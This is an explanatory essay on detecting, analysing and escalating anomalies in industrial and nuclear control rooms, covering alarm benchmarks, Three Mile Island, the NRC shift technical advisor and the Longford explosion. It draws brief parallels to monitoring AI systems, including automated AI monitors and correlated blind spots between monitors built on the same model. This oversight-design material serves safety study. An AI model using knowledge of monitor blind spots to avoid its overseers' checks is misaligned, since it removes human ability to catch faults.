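# Who notices, analyses and escalates anomalies in nuclear plants, industrial control rooms and AI companies

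## Noticing, analysing and escalating an abnormal reading

Nuclear plants, refineries and chemical works are monitored continuously, which involves three jobs: noticing an abnormal reading, working out what it means, and getting the plant changed or stopped in response. One person does all three in a small workshop, but in a large plant different people do them, often in different buildings, and a warning can get lost at any handover. Companies that run AI systems now divide the same work among employees, analysts and monitoring software.

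Suppose a steel drum in a refinery holds liquid on its way from one unit to the next, and a sensor sends the level to the control room every second. The level is normally near 50%. Over one night it rises slowly to 58%, although the flow meters on either side show no change. No alarm sounds, because the high-level alarm is set at 80% and the interlock, a device that automatically closes the feed valve, is set at 90%. The reading is still an *anomaly*, meaning that it departs from what one would expect in the current operating state, whether or not it triggers an alarm. During start-up, the same 58% might be normal.

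The control room operator spots the abnormal reading at three in the morning. She is one of the *front-line staff*, the people who run the system in real time (in an AI company, the employees and users who work directly with the AI system). She suspects the sensor is faulty and sends a colleague to read the gauge on the drum itself, but it also shows 58%, so she telephones a process engineer. He is the *specialist analyst*, someone whose job is to interpret data or alarms and who does not normally operate the plant. He looks at a month of readings and thinks a strainer on the outlet is clogging, but he cannot rule out a leak into the drum from a heat exchanger upstream. They take the matter to the shift supervisor, who can cut the feed, open the spare outlet or shut the unit down. This step is *escalation*, which means passing a concern to someone with more expertise or authority, inside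 or outside the organisation.

Two rules determine what happens if the discussion drags on. *Stop authority* is the recognised right to halt an operation without first getting permission, and to explain the decision afterwards. A *default action* is what the rules require if nobody has established the cause within a set time, for example halving the feed after two hours. Without a default, operators who are uncertain tend to carry on. A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers in September 2022. Insurance Journal's *Cause Determined in Ohio Refinery Fire That Killed 2* (2024) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the refinery did not shut down in time, "through the use of stop work authority or otherwise".

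If nobody acts, the drum's level keeps rising and the automatic defences activate one after another. *OperAItor* (2026) presents a test plant for AI agents that operate a chemical process. The plant follows the convention of setting alarm thresholds ahead of the protective limits, so a worsening condition first raises an alarm, then trips an interlock and finally stops the plant. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process. Each alarm comes on when the reading reaches a threshold L and goes off only when the reading falls below L − h, where h is the margin. With a threshold of 80% and a margin of 2%, the drum's alarm would sound at 80% and clear only below 78%, so a level hovering around 80% would not set it off repeatedly.

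### What counts as an alarm, and how many one person can handle

Plants have alarms because no one can watch everything. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, explains that there are too many parameters and components for individual operators to follow. It also warns that a badly designed alarm system can cause more trouble than it prevents, through floods of alarms, false positives and unclear messages.

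Two standards and a guide set the practice for managing alarms in the process industries. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a US-based standards body, issued ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016; according to ISA, its committee has begun work on a third revision. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the international standard, IEC 62682, and its first edition adapted ISA-18.2. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published the guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999; the fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Honeywell's *Demystifying Alarm Management Standards*, all three use similar measures of an alarm system's performance.

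An *alarm* here means an automatic signal that calls for a timely response from a person. ISA-18.2 has a narrower definition, and *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, explains each part of it. The signal must be audible or visible, so a limit that only writes to a log does not qualify. It must be meant for the operator, not for an engineer, a maintenance technician or a manager. It must indicate a problem, which excludes a message that a pump has stopped as planned. And it must require a timely response. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* gives the practical rule that there should be no alarm if the operator does not need to respond.

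The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that its threshold should leave the operator enough time to carry out that response before the condition gets worse. Suppose the drum's outlet blocks completely and the level climbs by one percentage point a minute. The operator then has ten minutes between the alarm at 80% and the interlock at 90%. If opening the spare outlet takes fifteen minutes, the alarm still meets the definition but comes too late for the operator to keep the level below 90%.

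The standards contain much less guidance for the engineer on the telephone. In the IEC's model of how an operator interacts with a process, the operator performs all three steps, which are to detect, diagnose and respond. For people in other roles, ISA published a separate technical report in 2023, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications*, which covers alerts, prompts and notices. A deviation that reaches only an analyst is therefore not an alarm as the standards define it, however serious it is, and the analyst is not automatically required to respond within a set time.

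IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which collects the benchmarks of ISA, the IEC and EEMUA, sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console in steady operation. About two is sub-optimal, and more than that is poor, because an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate a situation, take corrective action and see the reading begin to recover before handling the next alarm. During an upset, the rate should peak at no more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Anything faster is an alarm flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, and a plant should be in flood less than 1% of the time. Roughly 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are urgent, either the plant is grossly unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities wrongly.

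According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, operators can manage ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only when the alarms are simple.

Real plants have had far more alarms than these targets allow. One alarm every ten minutes makes 144 a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, where that means one every 43 seconds. The benchmark is attainable, though. Reising and Montgomery's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals met it. Both sets of figures are old, but the alarm rate at Toledo in 2022 was even higher. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* counts 3,712 alarms in the nearly twelve hours before the fire, an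 average of about 52 every ten minutes, and attributes delays and errors in the response to the excess. AIHA (2024), a US association for occupational health and safety, reports from the same investigation that there were 281 alarms in the worst ten minutes.

The Toledo flood also exposed a gap in the benchmarks. A twelve-hour flood takes up 1.7% of a month but only 0.14% of a year, so a plant that averages over a long enough period can meet the 1% target despite a flood of that length. In its *Status Change Summary*, CSB asks ISA to set targets for each flood's length, number of alarms and peak rate.

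### Rare faults and the arithmetic of false alarms

A *miss* is a real fault that nobody flags or that somebody dismisses, and a *false alarm* is a flag with no real fault behind it. Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and designers have a motive to lower it. In their work on hospital alarms, Bach and colleagues (2018) quote the view that a manufacturer is much more likely to be liable for an alarm that failed to sound than for any trouble caused by false alarms. They add that clinicians also set their alarms on a better-safe-than-sorry principle. This leads to many false alarms. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from clinical settings where between 85% and 99.4% of all alarms were invalid.

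Even good equipment can produce rates like these when the *base rate* is low. The base rate is the share of all readings, alarms or sessions in which a real fault is present. Suppose a plant takes 100,000 readings and 10 of them come from real faults, a base rate of one in ten thousand. A first screen, which may be software or a person scanning a display, catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 9 real faults and about 1,000 of the 99,990 healthy readings, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine.

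In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of real faults that the screen catches and f the share of healthy readings that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.0001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, this comes to 0.9%. Raising s hardly helps, because even a perfect catch rate would add only one real flag per 100,000 readings, against about a thousand false ones. The result depends almost entirely on f. For half of the flags to be real, f would have to drop from 1% to about 0.009%, or nine false flags in 100,000 readings. Engineers can lower f somewhat at the source. ISA's *Basic alarm design* (2024) covers how to choose deadbands (the margin h in the drum example) and time delays to reduce nuisance alarms.

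The other remedy is to have an analyst review the flags. The analyst keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real faults remaining | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings | 10 | none yet | – |
| After the first screen | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the analyst | about 8 | about 50 | 14% |

The second stage greatly reduces the work for whoever has to act on the flags. At ten minutes each, the thousand or so flags from the first screen would occupy one person around the clock for a week, while the 58 that remain would take less than ten hours. But a fault must now be caught at both stages, so overall detection falls from 90% to 81% (0.90 × 0.90), and roughly one more fault in ten is missed.

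Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the operator would have done with the unfiltered flags. The 90% figure assumes that she acts on every real flag among a thousand false ones, which nobody does during an alarm flood. If she would have picked out only six of the nine, the analyst has raised the number of faults that get a response from six to eight. Experiments have shown that people lose trust in a system that raises many false alarms and become less vigilant when a system seems reliable. The analyst's own errors are hard to correct because he gets quick feedback on only one kind. If he passes on a false flag, he receives a complaint within hours, but a real fault that he dismisses goes unnoticed until it grows, unless someone regularly reopens a sample of the cases he closed.

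### Where to put the specialist

An organisation that wants a second judgement can place the specialist who gives it in any of four positions. The position affects how quickly the specialist answers, what they know and how freely they can disagree.

The person who analyses an abnormal reading can work on the shift. The US nuclear industry has such a post, the shift technical advisor, an engineer who assesses abnormal events and advises the operators. This should be the fastest arrangement, because the adviser is close by at any hour and knows what has happened on the plant during the shift, such as which pump is out for repair and which valve somebody has just moved. But the adviser will be a generalist, and specialists, such as a refinery's expert on heat exchangers, will be off duty at night. The adviser is also only partly independent, because he sees the same displays as the crew, hears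 their explanation before he has formed his own, and has to keep working with them.

A separate engineering department has deeper knowledge and more distance from day-to-day production. Its engineers can spend a week on one puzzling trend, and their manager is not responsible for tonight's output. They are also better placed to see slow change. If the drum's level rises by one point per shift, each crew sees a reading much like the previous one, and only someone who plots the whole month will notice the rise. But the department is slower, because it keeps office hours and learns of an anomaly only if someone at the plant thinks it worth reporting. Its information may also be out of date, because a chart does not show that the crew changed the feed at midnight.

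In another arrangement, the specialist sits beside the operators and tells them which alarms to take seriously. This judge may be a person or an *automated monitor*, which is software, often an AI model, that reads a system's activity and flags suspicious cases for people to review. In an alarm flood, this could help the operators by giving them a short list in place of 281 alarms, but when there are few alarms it delays each one. The judge becomes very practised at assessing alarms but may know little else, and so misses a drift like the drum's, which triggers none. Independence is weakest here if the judge works from the same signals as the crew. Much also depends on whether the operators still see the alarms the judge rejects. If they don't, the judge has a veto rather than an advisory role, and the crew also misses any real alarm the judge wrongly rejects.

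The last possibility is a remote *monitoring and diagnostics centre*, where analysts watch equipment data from many plants and report deviations to them. The analysts can know things that no single site knows, because they may have seen the same model of pump begin to fail at five other plants. They are also not swayed by the local crew's hopes and deadlines. However, they cannot send anyone to look at the gauge, and they must give their warning by telephone to a busy person who does not know them. HSE, citing research on remote operation, cautions that when companies centralise control, communications often suffer and operators can lose their hands-on overview of the real plant. That research concerned running a plant from afar. A centre that only monitors leaves the operators in place, so it is mainly the centre's own analysts who lack that overview, though both sides face the difficulty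 of communication. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 has new material on alarm management for remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

### Checks in series and checks in parallel

Speed, knowledge and independence matter because of how the separate judgements combine. When each check must succeed for the warning to get through, the checks stand in series. Give the drum's chain some illustrative figures: the sensor and its display show the fault 95% of the time, the operator notices what they show 90% of the time, the engineer interprets it correctly 90% of the time, and the supervisor acts on his advice 95% of the time. The chance that the whole chain works is

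0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.73

Each link is reliable, but the chain fails more than one time in four, which is more often than its weakest link does. Adding an approval step in the middle, even one with a 0.95 probability of success, would lower the chain's probability of success to 0.69.

If a plant claims that an alarm and its operator together reduce risk more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats them as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic trips. A tenfold reduction means failing no more than once in ten demands. The four-link chain above, which succeeds with probability 0.73, reduces risk less than fourfold.

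Checks are in parallel when any one of them is enough. If two routes each catch 80% of faults and fail independently, both miss only 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of faults, so the pair catches 96%. Two mediocre routes therefore do much better than the chain of four good links. They also raise more false alarms, because either route can raise one. If each independently flags 1% of healthy readings by mistake, together they flag nearly 2%. The routes are parallel only as far as they stay separate. If both report to the same supervisor, who acts 95% of the time, the 96% falls to 91%. A remote centre that may only telephone the control room has this problem, whereas an operator with stop authority can act without going through the supervisor.

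Multiplying 0.20 by 0.20 is valid only if one route's failure does not make the other's more likely. Shared data breaks that condition. Suppose each route still catches 80% of faults, but both rely on one sensor, which shows the fault 90% of the time. Both routes miss the 10% of faults that the sensor does not show. Each route catches about 89% of the rest, and together they catch nearly 99% of them. Their combined total is therefore 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89% of all faults, well short of 96%. Adding analysts who read the same sensor cannot raise that total above 90%.

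Shared assumptions do the same harm and are harder to find, because they don't appear on wiring diagrams. If two engineers learned from the same colleague that the level in this drum always reads high after cleaning, both will dismiss a high reading, even if they use separate instruments. A second reviewer who knows the first one's verdict may repeat it. Two automated monitors built on the same AI model are likely to overlook some of the same things.

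The operator in the opening example did check the sensor by sending a colleague to read the gauge on the drum. But the matching readings were useful evidence only if the gauge and sensor had separate connections to the drum. If they shared a short pipe, dirt blocking it could have kept both readings at 58% while the drum filled. Using the flow meters to compare the total liquid pumped in with the total pumped out would have been the better check.

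## Three Mile Island and the engineer on every shift

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the cooling system of its second reactor opened and then failed to close. The reactor lost water through the valve for two hours and twenty-two minutes before anyone stopped the leak, and about half of the fuel melted. The operators had a level gauge that worked throughout, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

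The reactor heats water, which passes through steam generators and boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The reactor's own water is meant to stay liquid at 500 to 600°F, and high pressure keeps it from boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) compares this to a pressure cooker. The pressure comes from the pressuriser, a tall tank joined to the reactor's pipework, with water in its lower part and a cushion of steam above. The relief valve is at the top and opens if the pressure gets too high.

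No gauge at Three Mile Island measured the water level in the reactor vessel. The operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, which works as long as the only steam in the system is in the pressuriser. If water leaks from a pipe lower down, the pressuriser's level drops. But if the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, steam escapes and the pressure falls until hot water elsewhere in the system boils. The new steam takes up much more room than the water it came from and pushes water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rises while the total amount of water falls.

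The accident began when the pumps that feed the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened within seconds, and the reactor shut down automatically. After two minutes, the falling pressure also started high pressure injection, the emergency pumps that force water into the reactor. Then the crew saw the pressuriser filling. A full pressuriser has no steam cushion to absorb changes in pressure, and Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, trained operators never to let one fill up. Mike Derivan, then a shift supervisor at a sister plant, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that candidates who broke this rule failed the company's certification exam. Less than five minutes into the accident, the Three Mile Island crew used their authority to override the automatic system, which had responded correctly, and cut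 the injection to a fraction of its full flow.

Other readings pointed to the leak, but the crew had an explanation for some of them and overlooked others.

| Reading | What it indicated | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling while the pressuriser's level rose | Water was boiling outside the pressuriser | They trusted the level, as their training had taught them to |
| Relief valve's light off | Only that the electrical signal to open the valve had ended | They took it to mean that the valve had closed |
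| About 285°F in the pipe beyond the valve, where a procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve | Hot coolant was still escaping | The valve already had a slight leak, so the pipe normally ran hot |
| High pressure in the tank that collects the valve's discharge | The tank was overfilling, and it later burst its safety disc | The gauge was on a panel behind the main console |
| Water collecting in the reactor building's sump | Coolant was reaching the floor | They did not connect it with the valve |
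| Main coolant pumps vibrating | The pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water | They switched the pumps off to protect them |

Some of these explanations were reasonable on their own. The hot pipe, for example, no longer worked as a warning because the plant had kept running with a leaking valve and the operators had got used to high readings. They also faced more than a hundred alarms in the first few minutes. The modern benchmark for an upset is at most ten alarms in ten minutes.

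A simple comparison of pressure and temperature would have resolved the conflict. The margin to boiling is the water's boiling point at the current pressure minus its actual temperature. At the plant's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 650°F, so water at 580°F has a margin of 70 degrees. At 1,300 pounds per square inch, the boiling point is about 577°F, and the same water has no margin left. The crew had both readings and could have looked up the boiling point in a printed table, but nobody was assigned to do so at that moment. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made plants install a meter that displays this margin.

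Staff arriving for the next shift, who came to the problem fresh, found the leak. They began to arrive at about six o'clock, and the usual account credits one of their supervisors with suspecting the relief valve from the temperatures in the pipe beyond it. At 6:22 an operator closed the block valve on the same line. The pressure began to recover, but the crew still did not understand how much water was missing, and they did not restore full injection straight away. A suspicion about one valve was enough reason to close it, but to restore injection the crew would have had to give up the belief that a high level meant plenty of water.

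### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same fault had occurred eighteen months earlier at Derivan's plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. On 24 September 1977 the plant lost its feedwater, a relief valve opened and stuck, and the water level in the pressuriser rose. Derivan and his crew also turned off the high pressure injection. After about twenty minutes he realised what was happening, and they brought the plant under control without damage. The reactor was running at about 9% of full power, so there was much less heat to remove than at Three Mile Island.

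Five licensed operators took part in the decision to stop the injection at Davis-Besse, and none objected. They had all had the same training, so their agreement was hardly better evidence than one operator's opinion. If each had instead had an independent 20% chance of making the wrong decision, all five would have made it only about three times in ten thousand (0.20⁵ = 0.00032). According to Derivan, about a dozen operators at the two plants made the same decision, all convinced it was right.

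Reports of the event at Davis-Besse could have reached Three Mile Island through the regulator or the manufacturer. The plant's owner reported it to the NRC, whose regional office was unhappy that the report did not call the operators' action an error. Derivan explains that the person mainly responsible for writing the report had been in the control room and, having had the same training as the operators, believed their action was correct.

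Several engineers at Babcock & Wilcox saw the danger. The company's internal memos, which became public when a presidential commission questioned the people who wrote them, show where the warning stopped.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the company, wrote the first memo on 1 November 1977. He noted that the Davis-Besse operator had stopped the injection when the level began to recover, "without regard to primary pressure", and he suggested guidelines for customers. Derivan, drawing on a later analysis by business communication specialists, considers the memo too weak. Kelly was writing to people above him and asked for their "thoughts", not for a decision. He also did not explain that boiling had driven the level up, the feature that distinguished the event from the leaks operators had trained for.

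A colleague, J. F. Walters, consulted the training department and replied on 10 November that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. He joked that Kelly's proposal would turn every injection into a hydrostatic test, in which engineers fill a system completely and pressurise it to check its strength. Walters and the department both assumed that pressure and level would fall together in any loss of coolant. The training was based on this assumption, and Walters relied on it to reject Kelly's concern, even though Kelly had described an event in which it had failed.

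Three months later, Bert Dunn, a more senior employee who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling systems, raised the matter with Jim Taylor, the manager of licensing. In a memo on 9 February 1978, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) called it a serious concern that operators might stop the injection. He insisted that they keep it at full flow from its automatic start until it could fully make up for the heat coming from the reactor. A week later, he sent Taylor a second memo with a revised version of the rule.

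Dunn's rule would have worked even for an operator who knew nothing about boiling in the pipework, because it did not rely on the pressuriser's level. But the staff who dealt with customers worried that continued injection might fill the pressuriser and damage the plant. In August 1978 Donald Hallman, one of their managers, referred this concern to Bruce Karrasch, whose group was responsible for how the plant's systems worked together. By March 1979, Karrasch's group had not resolved it, and nobody had sent the plants a new instruction.

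The warning had therefore stayed inside the company for almost seventeen months. The engineers had noticed the problem, and Dunn had analysed it well enough to write a usable rule. Escalation failed because the memos went between departments and no one person had to decide by a set date. The company also had no default action for an unanswered safety question, such as sending a cautious interim instruction, so the old training stayed in force while Hallman waited for an answer.

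The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979. Derivan objects that it listed operator error as a fundamental cause and treated the missed warning from Davis-Besse as only a contributing factor. In his view, the root cause was the manufacturer's training, because the company did not understand how the plant would respond to a leak at the top of the pressuriser. He is not a neutral witness, since his own crew made the same decision. But Walters's memo strongly supports his account of the training, because Walters wrote it before the accident, when there was no lawsuit to defend. Derivan also claims that the investigators deliberately avoided blaming the manufacturer, but this is speculation.

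The right remedy depends on why the operators acted as they did. Stricter examinations might have been enough if they had departed from good training. But if they acted as they had been trained to, another operator with the same training would have added little, and the control room needed someone who could work out from physical principles that the training did not fit the situation.

### The shift technical advisor

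The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) concludes that the main deficiency was that the whole industry had paid too little attention to people's part in preventing and responding to accidents. Designers had tried to build a fail-safe machine that relied on the operator as little as possible in the first minutes of an emergency. The task force also wanted plants to recognise early signs of trouble before the trouble recurred in a worse form, as the stuck valve had.

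The best-known remedy was the shift technical advisor, an engineer assigned to every shift. In a letter to plant owners, NRC (1979) gave the role two functions, both to be carried out by people on site with engineering competence. The first was accident assessment, which meant working out what was happening in the plant during an abnormal event and advising the shift supervisor. This addresses what happened in the control room at Three Mile Island. The second was to study what had gone wrong at this plant and others and make sure the lessons reached the crew, which addresses the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse.

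The NRC's criteria called for an advisor with a bachelor's degree or the equivalent in engineering or science, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor did not need an operator's licence and had no controls to operate. The NRC separated the role so that at least one person in the control room would be free to compare inconsistent readings while the operators worked through procedures and alarms. An engineer with a table of boiling points could have made that comparison at Three Mile Island within a few minutes.

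But the role was only advisory. The shift supervisor kept the authority to decide, so an advisor who diagnosed a fault correctly still had to persuade someone who might have many more years in the control room. The advisor gave the plant a second way to notice and analyse faults, but not to act on them. The same letter announced that the NRC staff would propose a rule requiring a plant to shut down after certain human or procedural errors, especially repeated ones. Such a rule would have made shutdown the default, without anyone having to argue for it.

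The NRC at first presented the advisor as a temporary solution. After comments from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, the staff reconsidered how to provide the two functions and concluded that the advisor was the preferable "short-term method". The NRC also invited owners to propose alternatives that provided the same functions.

### Combining the advisor with a licensed operator

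Within a few years the NRC was considering whether a senior reactor operator could do the advisor's work. A senior reactor operator is licensed to direct the other operators as well as to handle the controls. If that person also had an engineering education, the plant might not need a separate advisor.

The regulator's staff expected combining the roles to improve diagnosis during the shift, bring operators and engineers closer together and make the operating staff more professional. The NRC's advisory committee endorsed the combination in December 1982 and again in August 1983, while noting that it moved away from having an advisor independent of the operations staff. By August 1984 the committee was worried that an advisor who was also an operator would lose an independent, "diverse" perspective, as the NRC summarised the objection in a reply to the committee's chairman (NRC, 1984).

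In October 1985 the NRC issued its Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift, which let a plant either keep a separate advisor or give the advisor's duties to one of the senior operators it already had to have on shift. A person in the combined role had to qualify for both jobs, as the advisory committee observed in a letter to the NRC. NRC's *Issue 134* adds that the combined role required either a professional engineer's licence or a bachelor's degree in engineering technology or physical science, whereas a separate advisor could have the equivalent of a degree. NRC (1986) then wrote to the plants, asking which arrangement they planned to use and encouraging them to combine the roles.

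There is a good case for combining the roles of senior operator and engineering advisor. A senior operator with an engineering education can act on a diagnosis without first having to convince anyone. They also know the plant from daily work. The crew is more likely to respect them than a recent graduate who has never run a reactor, and even independent advice is of little use if the crew ignores it.

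However, the senior operator is busiest during an accident, when a diagnosis is most urgent. This person directs the crew, follows the emergency procedures and decides what to do next, and will find it hard to step back and question decisions already made. Combining the roles also leaves one fewer person in the control room.

Some illustrative figures show what the choice depends on. Suppose an ordinary crew diagnoses 80% of serious faults correctly, and an independent advisor would catch 80% of those that the crew gets wrong. If the crew accepts correct advice, the two together succeed 96% of the time. Now suppose that when the crew is wrong, the advisor simply adopts its view in a share c of cases. The success rate becomes

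0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 × (1 − c)

If putting an engineer in the senior operator's post would raise the crew's own rate to 90%, a separate advisor does better than the combined role only if the advisor goes along with a mistaken crew less than 37.5% of the time (c < 0.375). At Davis-Besse all five licensed operators went along with the mistake, but they shared the same training. An engineer with a different education should follow the crew less often, though an advisor who works on the shift is only partly independent of the crew.

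In January 1986 the Commission also told its staff to start work on a rule that would require a degree in engineering or physical science from anyone applying for a senior operator's licence after 1 January 1991. It withdrew the proposal in 1989 and issued a policy statement instead. According to the NRC, the Commission now wanted each shift to have a team of licensed staff who combined academic knowledge with plant-specific training and long practical experience.

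### Other duties during an emergency

A separate advisor was not always free to assess the reactor. According to NRC's *Issue 175*, the regulator found in the early 1990s that some plants gave their advisors other jobs during an event, such as leading the fire brigade or serving as communicator, the person who keeps outside organisations informed. An advisor doing either job cannot also assess the reactor, and a serious accident may require all three jobs at once.

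In 1993 the NRC staff reported that 20 of the 79 sites with dedicated advisors had them on call rather than in the control room. The staff doubted whether on-call advisors could keep up with the state of the plant, which is the main advantage of having an advisor on the shift.

Licensees were less concerned. In an industry survey, 110 of the 113 licensees approached responded, and all said their staffing was adequate when measured against two real events, though they were judging their own arrangements. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre, looked more closely at seven facilities for the regulator and walked through accident scenarios with their staff. According to the NRC's summary, the plants had no systematic process for deciding how many people they needed, although suitable methods existed. Plants with reactors from similar manufacturers made very different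 decisions in the same scenario. All seven had more staff than the minimum, but they were also trying to cut costs.

The NRC sent these findings to the industry in 1995 and closed the issue the following year without new requirements. It saw too little basis for a general rule and preferred to deal with problems plant by plant. The 1985 policy therefore made sure that someone on shift had the engineering knowledge, but each plant still decided what other duties that person had in an emergency.

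### The rules in 2026

The federal staffing rule for existing US plants, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets minimum numbers of licensed operators but does not include a separate advisor. NRC's *Task I.A*, updated in August 2026, still traces the engineering requirement to the plan the agency drew up after Three Mile Island. Plants can meet the requirement with either arrangement in the 1985 policy. NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a chapter of the regulator's training manual, lists the advisor as a member of the operating crew. The NRC first preferred the advisor as a short-term measure, but the role has lasted for more than four decades.

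New reactor designs have begun to depart from this model. In 2021 the NRC approved a control room staffing plan with no shift technical advisor for small reactors designed by the US company NuScale. In 2024 it proposed separate rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. Applicants would have to explain how engineering expertise would be available to the crew, but would not have to fill a fixed post.

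How quickly that expertise must arrive depends on how quickly an accident can develop. If the crew at Three Mile Island had called an engineer after the first alarms, the advice would probably have come too late to stop them from cutting the injection. But the fuel stayed covered for more than an hour and a half after that, so even a telephone call half an hour into the accident could have prevented the damage if the engineer had asked for both the pressure and the temperature and the crew had followed the advice.

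## Longford: a gas plant whose engineers had moved to head office

US nuclear plants kept engineering expertise on every shift, but in 1992 Esso Australia, a subsidiary of the US oil company Exxon, moved the engineers at its Longford gas plant to Melbourne, about two hours away by road. On 25 September 1998 a heat exchanger at Longford broke open and released a cloud of gas, which caught fire. Peter Wilson and John Lowery died, and eight others were injured. Longford was the main source of natural gas for the state of Victoria. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

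A Royal Commission led by Daryl Dawson, a former High Court judge, reported in June 1999. Victoria's State Coroner summarised its findings and added his own in *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* (Johnstone, 2002). He relied mainly on the Commission's report and the company's later trial, so his agreement with the Commission is not independent evidence.

### How the exchanger became brittle

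Gas Plant 1, the oldest of three gas plants at Longford, opened in 1969. It passed incoming gas through cold oil in two towers called absorbers. The oil picked up heavier hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, and the plant then heated the oil to drive them off and reused it. On its way back to the absorbers, the hot oil flowed through heat exchangers, where it warmed the cold oil coming the other way without mixing with it. One of these exchangers, GP905, normally ran at about 100°C.

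On the morning of the accident, the pumps that circulated the hot oil stopped. Cold liquid from the absorbers kept flowing through GP905, with no hot oil to warm it. The Commission's modelling showed that the exchanger cooled to −20°C within half an hour and to −48°C within an hour. At −48°C its steel had become brittle and was liable to crack under strain.

GP905 broke because hot oil came back into it. The oil warmed one part of the vessel, which expanded while the part next to it stayed cold, and a weld between them cracked. A temperature difference of about 20°C would have been enough to crack the weld. The cold and the pressure inside were not enough to break the vessel on their own.

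The Commission thought that the exchanger would probably have survived if the operators had restarted the pumps within a reasonable time. When they got one going, almost four hours after the pumps had stopped, the restart caused the accident. By then the safe course was to keep hot oil out of the exchanger. Earlier, they could have prevented the danger by shutting off the flow of liquid from the absorbers.

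### Who saw the warning signs

The trouble began on the afternoon of Wednesday 23 September at the bottom of a tower called Absorber B. Condensate, a light liquid that forms when gas is chilled, was collecting there, and a faulty valve made its temperature hard to control. By Friday morning the condensate was above the top of the gauge. It probably spilled into the oil and disrupted the equipment downstream until an automatic switch stopped the pumps.

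Jim Ward was at the control panel that morning, and Ron Rawson was the operator out in the plant. Bill Visser was standing in as their supervisor.

| Time on 25 September | Sign | Who saw it and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | High level in Absorber B, with alarms on | The night panel operator often ran the tower this way and saw no danger |
| 7.30 to 8.22 | Absorber B cooled from −18°C to −26°C | Ward had told Rawson to close a bypass valve, and now told him to reopen it partly |
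| 8.20 | Alarm for low flow at the oil pumps | Ward apparently did not respond until 8.29, when he asked Rawson to restart them |
| About 8.30 | Oil leaking from GP922, a neighbouring exchanger | Rawson saw it, but accounts differ on whom he told and when |
| After 8.34 | Ice on GP905 and GP922 | Rawson noticed it while trying to get the pumps working |
| Before 11.00 | GP922 leaking at both ends | Rawson and Visser saw it, and Visser decided to shut the plant down |
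| After 12.16 | Ice on GP905 | Mike Shepard, a production co-ordinator, tried to reduce the flow of hot oil through it |

Visser's shutdown stopped the gas coming in but left the exchangers cold and under pressure. To stop the leak, the staff then decided to warm GP922 by restarting the oil, hoping this would close the gaps. One pump started at about 12.17, and GP905 failed eight minutes later.

Shepard told the Commission that he had realised an impact could fracture steel that was too cold. He asked Ward over the radio to adjust a controller called TRC4, but Ward heard "PRC4" and left TRC4 alone. A maintenance fitter named Vandersteen also saw the danger, and left the area by bicycle just before the explosion. Justice Cummins, who later sentenced Esso, said that the Navy had taught Vandersteen about the danger and that he was the only man who knew of it. "Only" seems slightly too strong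 given Shepard's evidence, although Shepard was worried about a blow to the steel and did not mention the effect of warming it.

The attempts to escalate were about the leak. Wilson, the most senior person on site, telephoned the plant manager, who was away. He was told to ring the production manager in Melbourne, who was out, so he left a message. Visser spoke to an electrical engineer, but about a pump that would not switch off. The Commission's chronology, as Johnstone gives it, includes no call to an engineer about the ice or whether it was safe to warm a frozen vessel.

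### Alarms that had become normal

In 1992 Esso changed the process to recover more ethane. In this mode the bottom of the absorbers ran at −20°C to −25°C instead of the usual −10°C, and alarms there came on regularly. Other readings stayed near their alarm limits and kept crossing them. The operators got used to running the absorbers for hours with alarms on. One said he had not known that high levels could be dangerous.

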